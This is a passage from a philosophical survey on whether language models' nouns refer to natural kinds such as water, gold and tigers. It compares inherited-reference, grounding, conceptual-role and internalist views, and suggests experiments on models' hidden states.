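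Unlike a photocopier, a language model writes new sentences. To work out what makes a new sentence meaningful, Lederman and Mahowald consider a simple model that copies single words at random from its training text. Each word it prints refers to what the original word referred to. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is a fluke and means nothing. They suggest this is because the model isn't sensitive to whether its training text was intelligible. A modern model is sensitive to this, because it reliably produces intelligible text after training on intelligible text and would produce gibberish after training on gibberish. Its new sentences are therefore meaningful even when they are false.

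This test doesn't depend on the details of the mechanism, which helps answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye's worry about tokens. A model may assemble a noun from fragments that don't refer to anything, so it isn't clear how the fragments could inherit a reference. Lederman and Mahowald would reply that even a model that works letter by letter can produce real words, if it reliably does so because its training text consisted of words.

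Lederman and Mahowald assume for simplicity that only proper names refer, so they don't say that a model's "water" refers to water. But if a photocopied "Shakespeare" refers, a photocopied "water" seems to refer too. Photocopies also count against the requirement that every producer of a word must intend to defer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that someone intended the sentence on the photocopy, but nobody intended the model's new sentence. The dispute then depends on whether sensitivity to intelligibility can replace an author's intention.

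### Dogs, mammals and oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that natural history alone doesn't explain what any word refers to, whoever uses it. He relies on the idea that explaining something means citing a difference that shows why it happened rather than something else. His example is paresis, which affects only people with untreated syphilis, and only one in ten of them. If José never had syphilis, John's untreated syphilis explains why John has paresis and José doesn't, but it wouldn't explain why John has it and another untreated patient doesn't.

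The history of how people have used "water" explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ around them. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because every sample of H2O they used the word for also contained oxygen.

Ostertag considers the reply that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H2O. But chemists also ask for glasses of water, so the reply has to be limited to their scientific communications. Even in those, what they mean by "water" varies. A chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but for some experiments she will mean something much more specific. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could without the beliefs and abilities that the word's history was supposed to make unnecessary.

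Causal theories of reference face a more general version of this difficulty, the qua problem ("qua" is Latin for "as"). Suppose the word "dog" began when someone pointed at a few dogs and said "I'll call these dogs". The dogs were also mammals and animals, and perhaps all brown, so a causal theory has to explain why the word came to stand for dogs rather than for mammals, animals or brown things. Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, raises the same question about horses, and takes the problem to suggest that the causal theory depends on some unexplained intentionality, a capacity to have one thing in mind rather than another.

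Many philosophers respond with a hybrid theory that requires the namer to have had a rough description in mind, such as "this species of animal", which rules out mammals in general and brown things as what the name refers to. But the causal theory is appealing largely because it explains how people can name things they are badly wrong about. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, we would conclude that cats aren't animals, rather than that cats don't exist.

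Max Deutsch has argued that no description is needed, because causation already selects some properties and ignores others. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the cause may be the heat and not the acidity. Similarly, someone says "I dub this an elephant" because the thing is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that an effect almost never depends on just one property. On the usual test, a property matters if the effect would not have occurred without it. The heat passes this test, but so does the thickness of the glass. In the same way, if the animals that people named "dogs" had not been mammals, they would not have been dogs, and nobody would have called them "dogs". Being a mammal therefore passes the test as well as being a dog, but the word should refer to only one of them.

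Another proposal is that the word attaches to whichever property explains most of the sample's visible features. Being a dog explains more about a dog's looks and behaviour than being a mammal does. This gives the right answer for "dog" but makes it harder to explain how anyone could have introduced "mammal" in the same way.

None of this is a special problem for models when they inherit words from us. People have applied "dog" to poodles but not to cats, and "mammal" to both. Whatever made "dog" stand for dogs did so before anyone trained a language model. If nothing did, our own word is indeterminate and the model's is no more so. Ostertag's oxygen example therefore shows that reference depends on more than history alone, but it doesn't show that models can't inherit reference. He accepts that there would be no obstacle in principle if models had referential intentions, or if reference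 didn't require deference. He doubts that either condition holds, and the best replies available are Koch's account of training and Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier.

### Words that models invent

Inheritance can't explain what a newly invented word refers to. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them, and describe their life. It described a revolutionary, "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that followed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody in the training text had called him that. In a second example, a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist before.

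Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that could give such names their reference, and find a problem with each candidate. Human feedback during training can't be essential, because models without it could do the task nearly as well. The developers' intentions can't be essential either, since a team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user's intentions can't be essential because a random process could generate the prompt. They find the reader's intentions the most promising candidate, but a reader can also find a meaning in marks the wind left in the sand. They conclude that we should either deny that the new names refer or take more seriously the idea that models have intentions. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough, and on that view models may already have them.

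Invented kind terms raise the same problem, and some raise a further one. Suppose a model coins "stravel" for the largest striped cat in Asia. If "stravel" merely abbreviates this definition, its reference to tigers is derivative too, because every word in the definition is inherited. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by description in this way. But if "stravel" is to work like "tiger", it must keep referring to the species even if the definition turns out to be wrong, so the model must be naming the species rather than abbreviating the definition. When people coin a word, their intention settles which they are doing, so this case is no easier to explain than Marion Starlight.

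Suppose the model draws twenty new figures, calls seven of them "drefs" without defining the word, and then draws more. To name one figure, it only has to single out that figure. For a kind term, something must also determine which other figures count, and the seven samples may share a shape, a size and a symmetry. This is the qua problem again, but without generations of human use to help resolve it. The best evidence about what "dref" applies to would be how the model later uses the word, and perhaps which property of the figures its hidden states track as it does so.

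### What hidden states could still show

If the history of human use alone fixes what a noun refers to, a model's hidden states seem irrelevant to the reference of an inherited word like "water". Suppose developers on Twin Earth trained a model on text identical to ours, written before anyone there knew any chemistry, and ended up with exactly the same weights. The two models' hidden states would match, but our model's "water" would refer to H2O and theirs to XYZ. Conversely, two models trained on our text would both use "water" to refer to H2O, even if their hidden states were quite different. A model whose states for "elm" and "beech" were indistinguishable would still refer to two kinds of tree, as Putnam did even though he couldn't tell them apart. On this view, no probe, feature or intervention can confirm or refute that a model's noun refers to a kind, so defenders of inherited reference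 can't cite a successful probe as support. Researchers who offer such findings as evidence about reference are assuming some other theory, such as Coelho Mollo and Millière's in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which requires inner states selected for carrying information.

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that reference can pass through language, but points out that a historical chain doesn't explain how the model's internal organization lets the inherited reference guide its behaviour. That question is about hidden states, and the answer could be interesting even if it had no bearing on what the words refer to.

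Words with more than one history are an exception. "Kim won't eat the kiwi" could be about a fruit or a bird, and the training text contains both uses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only a speaker's intention can settle such cases. Mandelkern and Linzen had argued a year earlier that the surrounding words can settle them without one, and that BERT's hidden states for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a hidden state can be evidence of which history a particular use continues, though it still doesn't create the connection with birds or fruit. Green accepts that some cases may have no answer.

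The version of the causal theory also matters. On Kripke's version, a borrowed word keeps its reference until someone intends to change it. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, so its reference can shift without anyone noticing. Koch suggests that for a model the relevant information could be statistics about the words surrounding the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if most of a model's information about "Muhammad" came from a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer even when telling some other Muhammad his credit score. If something like Evans's view is right for common nouns, researchers would need to know what information a model associates with a noun before they could trace its source.

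That could become a practical question when developers retrain a model, for example on text from a community that calls elms "beeches". If "beech" now produces the states and answers that "elm" used to, that is some evidence that the model has switched to the new community's word. A change in the states alone would not be enough. When people learned that whales aren't fish, much of what they associated with "whale" changed, but they went on talking about the same animals. To tell whether "beech" has changed its reference or only its associations, researchers would have to check whether the retrained model still applies the word to descriptions of the trees it used to call beeches.

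## The view that inner states can themselves refer to kinds

A model's hidden states might contain a pattern that is strong whenever the model processes text about gold. If words inherit their reference from human use, the word "gold" in the model's output refers to gold whatever this pattern does. Some philosophers make the further claim that the pattern itself can be about gold. If they are right, the word's meaning comes from both its human use and what happens inside the model.

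The gold state might stand for any of four things:

- the chemical element, whose atoms have 79 protons
- gold-looking stuff, which includes pyrite, or fool's gold
- what texts say about gold, meaning the pattern of words that surround "gold" in writing
- the word "gold"

Some of the things a state for gold might stand for are easy to tell apart. A state that stood for the word "gold" should be strong for "Ms Gold" and weak for "element 79". A state that stood for gold-looking stuff should be strong when a text describes a glittering yellow lump of pyrite, and weak when it describes tiny gold particles suspended in water, which look red. It is much harder to tell whether a state stands for the element or for the texts about it. Chemistry books distinguish gold from pyrite and mention the red suspensions, so a state that merely followed patterns in the books would get these cases right too.

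### A link to the world and a history of selection

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines characters only with more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models raise the same problem, with vectors in place of symbols. They call it the vector grounding problem and argue that models can solve it.

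Researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses. A gold state might have a link to a picture of gold (sensorimotor grounding), to words such as "metal" (relational), to an entry in a database (epistemic), or to an understanding that two speakers have reached about what they mean (communicative). Each of these links leads to another representation, and it is still unclear how that one connects to gold. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the sense that matters is referential grounding, a link between the state and the metal itself. It follows, surprisingly, that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient. They doubt that CLIP, a system that learned to match images with captions, qualifies, because its training rewarded good matches and nothing else. (Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, replies that the problem remains unsolved, since grounding is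 something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them.)

On this account, the gold state refers to gold if it carries information about gold through a causal connection and selection has given it the function of carrying that information. This sense of "function" comes from biology, where hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. A state with the function of tracking gold is wrong when it responds to pyrite.

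The informational condition is easier to meet, because human-written text can connect a model to gold indirectly. Most people's only connection to enriched uranium is also indirect, and they can still think about it. Williams (2025) raises a difficulty in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, which is that people constantly write about things that are absent or don't exist. Much writing about gold, for example, concerns dragons' hoards and El Dorado. This weakens the connection between the word and the metal but doesn't eliminate it, since fantasy writers learned about gold from a community that had the metal.

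Preference fine-tuning is the more direct way to meet the condition about selection. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and an algorithm then makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. If the judges prefer "Gold doesn't rust" to "Gold rusts in damp air", training strengthens whatever inner states lead to the true answer, and does so because that answer is true. Success then depends on the metal as well as the text. The model may still make many mistakes about gold, because a state can have a function that it often performs badly.

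The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal stage of training and isn't why language models are impressive, so it would be odd if it made the difference between meaning and its absence. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a system's impressiveness has nothing to do with whether its states mean anything, since many simple animals have meaningful states. That seems right, but there is a more serious worry about the judges. They rarely test any metal. They compare an answer with what they believe or can look up, so if they shared a false belief about gold, training would strengthen the false answer. Although the judges are mostly right, and training could be said to select for truth through them, the algorithm responds only to their approval. This adds a fifth candidate for what the state tracks, which is what the judges believe about gold. To tell whether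 the state tracks those beliefs or the element itself, researchers would have to look at questions that the judges got wrong.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining alone. They note that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model that memorized sentences would have to store a vast number about gold rings, coins and fillings, while one that tracked a few properties of gold could predict most of them. Training should therefore favour states that track the hidden causes of the text. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It developed states for the contents of each square, and when researchers altered one of these states, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. But Othello has strict rules and a fixed set of pieces, unlike writing about gold. They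 claim only that pretraining may produce states whose function is to track such causes in limited domains.

On this account, two identical models could differ in what they represent because their histories differ. An untrained model's random starting weights could, in principle, match those of a fully trained one by chance. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the untrained model's gold state would refer to nothing, although every experiment inside the two models would give the same results. Experiments on a model can therefore count against the claim that a state refers to gold, but establishing the claim also requires a record of how the model was trained.

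### Which content the gold state has

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* surveys more theories of representation and argues that language models meet the main conditions of each. If so, the models' states represent something, but the theories differ on what the gold state represents.

Informational theories require a state to make what it represents more probable or, in Dretske's strict version, certain. When the gold state is strong, all four candidates are more likely to be involved, so the looser version doesn't determine which one the state represents. The strict version seems to favour the text, because the state might guarantee that the model has just read something about gold but can't guarantee anything about metal.

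Jerry Fodor's causal theory compares the causes of a state and asks which depend on which. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras cause that thought. Zebras would still cause it if nobody ever painted a mule, so the thought is about zebras. The theory also explains why the gold state isn't about pyrite, which presumably triggers it only because gold does. But gold affects a text-only model only through text. If text stopped triggering the state, gold would have no effect on it, whereas text would go on triggering it even if all gold vanished. By Fodor's test, the state then seems to be about text. The same problem arises when someone sees a dog, because, as Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a pattern of reflected light always comes between the dog and the viewer's brain. If the test implies that we think about patterns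 of light and never about dogs, the test is probably wrong.

Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that the causal link doesn't have to be direct, or even run from the thing to its representation. A fall in air pressure causes both a storm and a change in a barometer's reading, so the reading can represent the coming storm although neither causes the other.

On structural theories, a state represents gold if it is related to the states for silver, copper and lead as gold is related to those metals, much as distances on a map match distances on the ground. There is some evidence of such matches in text-only models, whose states for colour words partly reproduce the similarities that people see between colours. But Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that several things can share one structure, and Williams argues that text is an obvious rival candidate for what the states represent. If the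 relations within writing about metals mirror those between the metals, states that match one will match the other. Some matches are also accidental. Landau and Keren cite work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that many reported similarities between large models disappeared once they allowed for the greater number of chance matches in bigger models.

Teleosemantic theories, which Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, explain what a state represents by what selection favoured. Their proponents disagree even about very simple animals. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Karen Neander holds that it represents small, dark, moving things. Nicholas Shea, discussing the similar case of frogs, holds that the state represents flies or nutritious objects, because catching those preserved the habit of snapping. On Neander's view, the gold state probably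 stands for the sort of description that the model can detect, while on Shea's it stands for whatever made the model's responses successful, which could be the element if training rewarded truth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière mention this problem only in a footnote. They think that once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations, it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has. That is reasonable if we only want to know whether a state is about the world, since a rough answer may explain the model's behaviour well enough. But whether a state refers to a kind depends on exactly which content it has. For example, a state that represents anything that looks like gold would be about the world, but it would not refer to gold.

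Landau and Keren recommend looking at how the rest of the system uses a state. If later layers use the gold state only to predict "rush" or "medal" after "gold", we have no reason to explain the state in terms of the metal. If they also use it to infer that a ring won't rust or that a coin is too light to be genuine, that explanation becomes better. Researchers could adapt an experiment on artefacts that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, in which Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories about an object and asked whether it counted as, say, a mop. The stories varied why someone had made the object, its physical structure, and how someone used it. All three affected GPT-4's answers, but the reason for making the object mattered less than its structure and use, as it does for people. Similar stories about a lump of metal could vary its colour and composition independently. If the gold state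 followed the composition, that would count against the view that the state refers to gold-looking stuff, but not against the view that it refers to what texts say.

### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks it is a mistake to look for a single link between a state and a thing. When other people refer to gold, we can observe that they tell it apart from pyrite, accept corrections, draw conclusions, and recognize the topic under a new description. Rhee calls this organized set of abilities and associations a referential profile. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, but a model has to rely on the traces that human profiles leave in text. Training spreads these traces over many weights, and the context determines which part becomes active. Rhee's example is "Paris", which a model must treat differently in a sentence about the French capital and one about Paris, Texas. Similarly,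 a jeweller's question about gold might activate what the model has learned about carats, and a chemist's question might activate what it has learned about atomic number, so there may be no single state for gold.

On this account the profile refers to whatever its parts converge on, which is presumably the metal. To test for convergence, a researcher could tell a model that a gold ring has turned out to be brass, and check whether its answers about the ring's price, weight and tendency to tarnish all change together. But convergence alone can't fix what a profile refers to, because people on Twin Earth who knew no chemistry could have the same profile for a different yellow metal. The history of human use is also needed. Rhee accepts this and claims only a derivative kind of reference for models. The proposal helps explain how a model could use inherited reference, but it gives little support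 to the idea that inner states can refer without it.

### Does training select only for facts about text?

The main objection to this view is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If a falsehood about gold is the most probable continuation, training strengthens the states that produce it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) takes this line, describing models' states as tuned to regularities in text rather than to content. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that models acquire their states by predicting text rather than through inquiry aimed at truth.

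Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. A model continuing a physics textbook would benefit from states that track the physics. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish the immediate function of predicting the next token from further functions that a model performs by predicting it. Williams adds that a model might represent the facts even when it has to write something false. When writing as an alchemist, for instance, it might start from an accurate representation of gold and then adjust its answer to suit the speaker.

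These replies show that training on text could produce states about gold, but not that it does. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) consider a sceptic who grants that efficient prediction requires states that correlate with the causes of the text, but denies that this correlation makes the states about those causes. To answer this sceptic, researchers need cases where the facts and the texts disagree.

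Williams proposes an experiment of this kind using capital cities, since writers may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. For gold, a similar experiment could use density. Gold is much denser than lead, at about 19.3 grams per cubic centimetre against 11.3, but people say "heavy as lead". Researchers could shift a model's states for a set of metals towards the metals' real densities, or towards how often writers call each one heavy, and see which change helps the model more. "Helps" should mean that the model predicts text better if it has only been pretrained, or that it gives more true answers if developers have also trained it to be truthful. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues have done part of this with places. When they pushed a model's state for a city away from the city's real coordinates, the model got worse at naming the city's country, but they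 didn't test the rival explanation based on text.

### What the view needs from experiments

Defenders of inherited reference can accept almost any result from inside a model. Someone who claims that the gold state refers to gold needs quite specific ones:

- **Range:** The state is strong for gold under many descriptions and in several languages, and weak for pyrite, brass and people called Gold.
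- **Use:** Changing the state changes the model's answers about rust, density and value in the right direction, and not just the probability of the word "gold".
- **Facts against texts:** Where common phrases or popular errors conflict with the facts, bringing the state closer to the facts helps the model more than bringing it closer to the phrases does.
- **Error:** The state sometimes responds to something that isn't gold, the model gives a wrong answer as a result, and correcting the state corrects the answer.
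- **Training history:** Comparisons of the model at different stages of training show that the state developed or survived because it helped the model to give true answers about gold, or to predict text by tracking gold.
- **The kind itself:** The state contributes to judgements about gold as a substance, such as "Gold is rarer than silver", as well as to judgements about particular rings and coins.

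## The views that models have no reference to kinds

Some scholars who doubt that language models refer to kinds think a model can have most of the meaning of "tiger" without referring to tigers, while others think its words have no meaning at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

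### What text leaves out

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things people use language to get across. An intent is about something outside language, even if it is only an imagined world. In symbols, the relation is a set of pairs:

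M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller treat meaning as a relation between expressions and intents. This relation might pair "Open the window!" with a wish about a particular window. Training text contains expressions but no intents, so they conclude that a system that only predicts text can't learn the relation, however much text it gets. They think such a system also can't learn the standing meanings that a language's conventions give to its words.

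Bender and Koller illustrate this view with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, and eventually cuts B off and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well enough, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't help.

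Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the bear emergency, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus would now be much harder to detect. This doesn't refute the argument, which covers only systems trained on form alone, because developers also train these chatbots on human feedback and often on images. Two of Bender and Koller's other examples test the claim more clearly. In one, a model that has seen a great deal of Java code, but never the inputs and outputs of a program, must run a program. In the other, a model that has seen English text and unlabelled photographs must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair because the training data lack what the model would need, and say that this is their point.

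*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all. The argument does seem to depend mostly on the definition. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a system that receives only language never observes that link. But we can sometimes infer things we can't observe, and not everyone accepts this definition.

### Meaning from a concept's role

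Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning requires reference. We understand "justice" and "wit", which have no discernible referent, as well as "aphid-sized accordion", which nobody has made, and "perpetual motion machine", which nobody could make. We can even reason that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio, a large park in the city.

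Piantadosi and Hill's most useful example for common nouns is "postage stamp", because stamps are ordinary objects that we can point to. But a stamp could be made of glass, larger than a house, or a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. Nobody has considered all the possible referents, so they conclude that the referents can't determine the concept. Something is a stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

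These examples show that a word can be meaningful without a referent, so meaning isn't simply reference. But they don't show that "tiger" would mean the same if there had never been any tigers. And "stamp" may already apply to glass stamps even though we hadn't thought of them.

The underlying theory, conceptual role semantics, holds that what a concept means depends on what a thinker does with it, especially in inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives a simplified example, in which someone has the concept *vixen* if they are ready to call any female fox a vixen and to conclude that any vixen is a mammal. The theory explains how a person can believe that table salt dissolves but doubt that sodium chloride does. The two terms refer to the same substance but have different roles in the person's thinking. The theory also suits terms that people learn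 together, such as "force", "mass" and "acceleration", which are hard to define except through one another.

According to Piantadosi and Hill, researchers cannot determine a model's meanings from its architecture, training data or training task, and have to examine how its inner states relate to one another. One method is to measure how similar a model's states are for every pair among a few hundred nouns, then compare the results with people's judgements of the same pairs. If "tiger" is closer to "lion" than to "chair" in both sets, and most other pairs match, that is evidence that the nouns have similar roles in the model and in people. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies that found such matches for colours and for scales such as "small" to "big".

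But similarity captures only part of a word's role. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, while we can infer "mammal" from "vixen" but not the reverse. "Cat" and "dog" may have very similar vectors although nothing is both a cat and a dog. To find out whether a model captures the rest of a word's role, researchers have to test which conclusions it draws.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* doubts that the theory applies to models, since their processing doesn't resemble the inferences it describes. Piantadosi and Hill can answer that the kind of processing doesn't matter. On their account, a state means "and" if it interacts in the right way with the states for "true" and "false", and a network could learn to reproduce that pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND-gate in an electrical circuit has the same pattern, with high and low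 voltage in place of true and false, but doesn't mean anything. They think the pattern amounts to conjunction only if the things it joins already have content. A role theorist would reply that a model's "and" joins sentences with rich roles of their own, whereas the gate joins voltages. But the dispute is over whether any amount of structure is enough to produce content.

### Two liquids with one role

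Twin Earth is a harder test for the role view. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets drew the same conclusions from calling something "water", such as that it was wet and would put out fires. If this role were the word's whole meaning, "water" would mean the same on both planets, although it refers to H2O on one and XYZ on the other.

Piantadosi and Hill point out that "water" already had a meaning before chemists discovered its composition. The discovery enriched the concept by connecting it with "hydrogen" and "oxygen", and they think it even led people to revise what the word referred to. Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that models inherit reference from human use, think the discovery obviously didn't change the word's meaning, since what scientists discovered was that water was H2O. Either way, the discovery doesn't explain how the two words differed before it.

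Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, describes two better replies. The first divides meaning into an internal role, which is the same on both planets, and an external factor, such as a causal history, which picks out the liquid. The second extends the role into the world, so that it includes seeing and drinking the liquid. These "long-arm" roles differ between the planets because the liquids do.

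Both replies protect the role theory, but they weaken the case that models don't refer. If meaning has two factors, a model could have the internal one and get the external one from human text. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, thinks that two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, would refer to different liquids even if they had contact with the world only through language. He sees no obvious reason why models couldn't differ in the same way, if they can refer at all. If roles have long arms instead, whether a model refers to water depends on whether its role for "water" can reach the liquid through other people's writing. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that human roles depend on sensory experience and social norms, and that models learn only shadows of them. Piantadosi and Hill partly agree. They say the octopus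 lacks some parts of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but has others.

Piantadosi and Hill don't rule out reference, despite titling their paper "Meaning without reference in large language models". They call reference one optional aspect of a word's role that matters for some concepts but not others. Their argument is best understood as showing that models could have much of what makes up meaning even if they don't refer to anything.

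One could also question how strictly "water" follows chemical composition. *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) describes three experiments in which ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central in categorizing things. This makes the Twin Earth verdict less clear-cut, but if underlying nature counts at all, a role based on appearance and use is still incomplete.

It is also hard in practice to decide which inferences belong to a role. If all of them do, a model that learns that tigers can swim changes what it means by "tiger", and probably no two speakers mean the same thing by it. Role theorists can count only a core, such as the inference from "tiger" to "animal", or accept roles that are similar enough. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that to count the inferences two speakers share, we must already know that their concepts are the same. The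 theory also has to explain why it is an error to take a coyote for a dog, since people sometimes do this and it is part of how they use "dog". Block calls conceptual role semantics a framework for a theory, since its supporters haven't agreed on such details. Until they do, a researcher can't say exactly what a model would have to infer about tigers to have the concept.

### An internalist denial

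Baggio and Murphy agree with Piantadosi and Hill that meaning comes from a system's internal states, but think that models have the wrong ones. As internalists, they hold that a word's meaning is a set of instructions to systems in the speaker's mind. Pietroski (2020), whose work they draw on, argues that one word can give access to different concepts on different occasions. On this view, words themselves don't refer to things, but people can use them to refer, as when someone uses "that lion" to refer to an animal.

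Baggio and Murphy also object that Mandelkern and Linzen generalize from "Peano" and "water", which are poor guides to other words. Every word has a history of use, but the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to concepts instead of to an object or a substance. "Here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and it is unclear where a language model is. The objection is a fair warning about vocabulary in general, but it is weaker against the claim that "tiger" and "gold" inherit their reference, since theories of inheritance suit these words best. Baggio and Murphy even call the claim valid for this narrow class, though they reject the notion of reference behind it.

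They argue that a language model lacks the mental systems that words instruct and can't form an intention to communicate, so it fails to refer by internalist standards as well as externalist ones. But they don't want to conclude that its sentences are never true or false. If "Peano taught in Bologna" meant nothing when a model printed it, it would be false only under a reader's interpretation, and they worry that Bender and Koller's argument makes truth depend too much on readers. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* something without the model referring to it. An AI-written summary of research on electrons would be about electrons, because "electron" stands for them in human language. This is hard to distinguish from a modest form of inherited reference. If the summary can be false because of what electrons are like, the word "electron" in it seems to have the connection that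 Mandelkern and Linzen wanted.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the conclusion that Baggio and Murphy want to avoid. If a chatbot prints that a bat is a mammal that can fly, they think there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. Readers choose the animal because it makes the sentence relevant and informative, and they can learn something true by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue partly that a model encodes "bat" with the same vector in both senses. This is true of the input embedding but not of later hidden states, though they could still deny that a hidden state is an intention.

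### Tigers, chairs and unicorns

These scholars' arguments have fairly clear consequences for a model that has learned only from text, though none of them discusses "tiger", "chair" and "unicorn" together.

| Noun | Piantadosi and Hill | Bender and Koller | Baggio and Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | The model has much of the meaning but lacks parts of the role, such as what tigers look like. Reference may be another part. | The model has learned how the word behaves in text and not what people use it to convey. | The model's text can be about tigers, but neither the model nor the word refers to them. |
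| chair | Links with sitting and furniture probably matter more than any set of actual chairs. | The same gap remains, however much the model has read about furniture. | A person's word calls on concepts and mental systems that the model lacks. |
| unicorn | The lack of a referent is no obstacle, so the model may have nearly all of the meaning. | The model lacks the meaning, because people's intents concern an imagined animal, which is still outside language. | People connect the word with their own inner models of the world, and a language model lacks the right kind. |

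The disagreement is sharpest over "unicorn". The word has no referent, so if models lacked only a connection to the animals, they should do as well with it as people do. Piantadosi and Hill can accept that conclusion, but Bender and Koller, like Baggio and Murphy, can't, because they think people's grasp of the word involves something other than a referent.

### Søgaard's five positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the literature using two notions. Inferential semantics concerns how expressions relate to one another, and referential semantics concerns how they relate to the world. He finds five standard positions:

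1. John Searle and Bender and Koller hold that models have syntax and no semantics.
2. William Rapaport, Piantadosi and Hill, and Baggio and Murphy hold that models have inferential semantics only.
3. Ellie Pavlick and Søgaard himself, in earlier work, hold that models also have referential semantics because their internal structure matches the structure of other things.
4. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Lederman and Mahowald hold that models have both because they belong to chains of communication that lead back to the world.
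5. Patrick Butlin and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that models can acquire referential semantics from human feedback, so that only chatbots refer.

The third position requires neither a history of human use nor selection for true answers. Søgaard's main evidence for it is that researchers can match the vectors for two languages, and extract a bilingual dictionary, without first telling the system which words correspond. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential relations. Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that if similar methods ever translated as well as systems trained on paired sentences, it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. So the same experiment could support either side, depending on what one already thinks translation requires.

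Søgaard calls what he has shown "weak" referential semantics, which links a model's vectors to other representations, such as those of a vision system. "Strong" referential semantics would link the vectors to the world itself. Someone who denies that a model's "tiger" refers to the species can still accept that the model has weak referential semantics.

He favours a sixth position, that models refer through both their internal structure and their external history. Colour words might depend more on structure, and proper names more on history. He thinks history alone is too permissive a criterion, because a model that had learned only that full stops often precede capital letters would have the same causal link to human writing as any other model. Rhee's account of referential profiles also combines history with internal organization.

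The scheme seems to include every main option, but some of the labels fit badly. Baggio and Murphy deny that models have the mental systems needed for meaning, so they arguably belong with the first position. Hattiangadi and Schoubye belong there too, but they think models lack an intention, which no amount of world knowledge would supply. Søgaard himself suspects that the first two groups largely agree about what models can do and disagree about whether to call it semantics.

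### Questions for experiments

No experiment can settle whether a conceptual role counts as a meaning. But the views do differ on some questions that experiments could help to answer:

1. Does a model draw the inferences that make up a noun's role, in the right direction and in unfamiliar cases? Researchers could tell it that a country has replaced paper stamps with phone codes, and check whether its answers about buying, attaching and losing stamps all change. Failure would count against Piantadosi and Hill. Success wouldn't trouble Bender and Koller, who already accept that models learn a reflection of meaning.
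2. Can a model that has learned only from text match nouns to things? Bender and Koller's argument implies that it can't do so without further training. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a few examples were enough to align a model's structure with the real one, which suggests that much of what it needed was already there.
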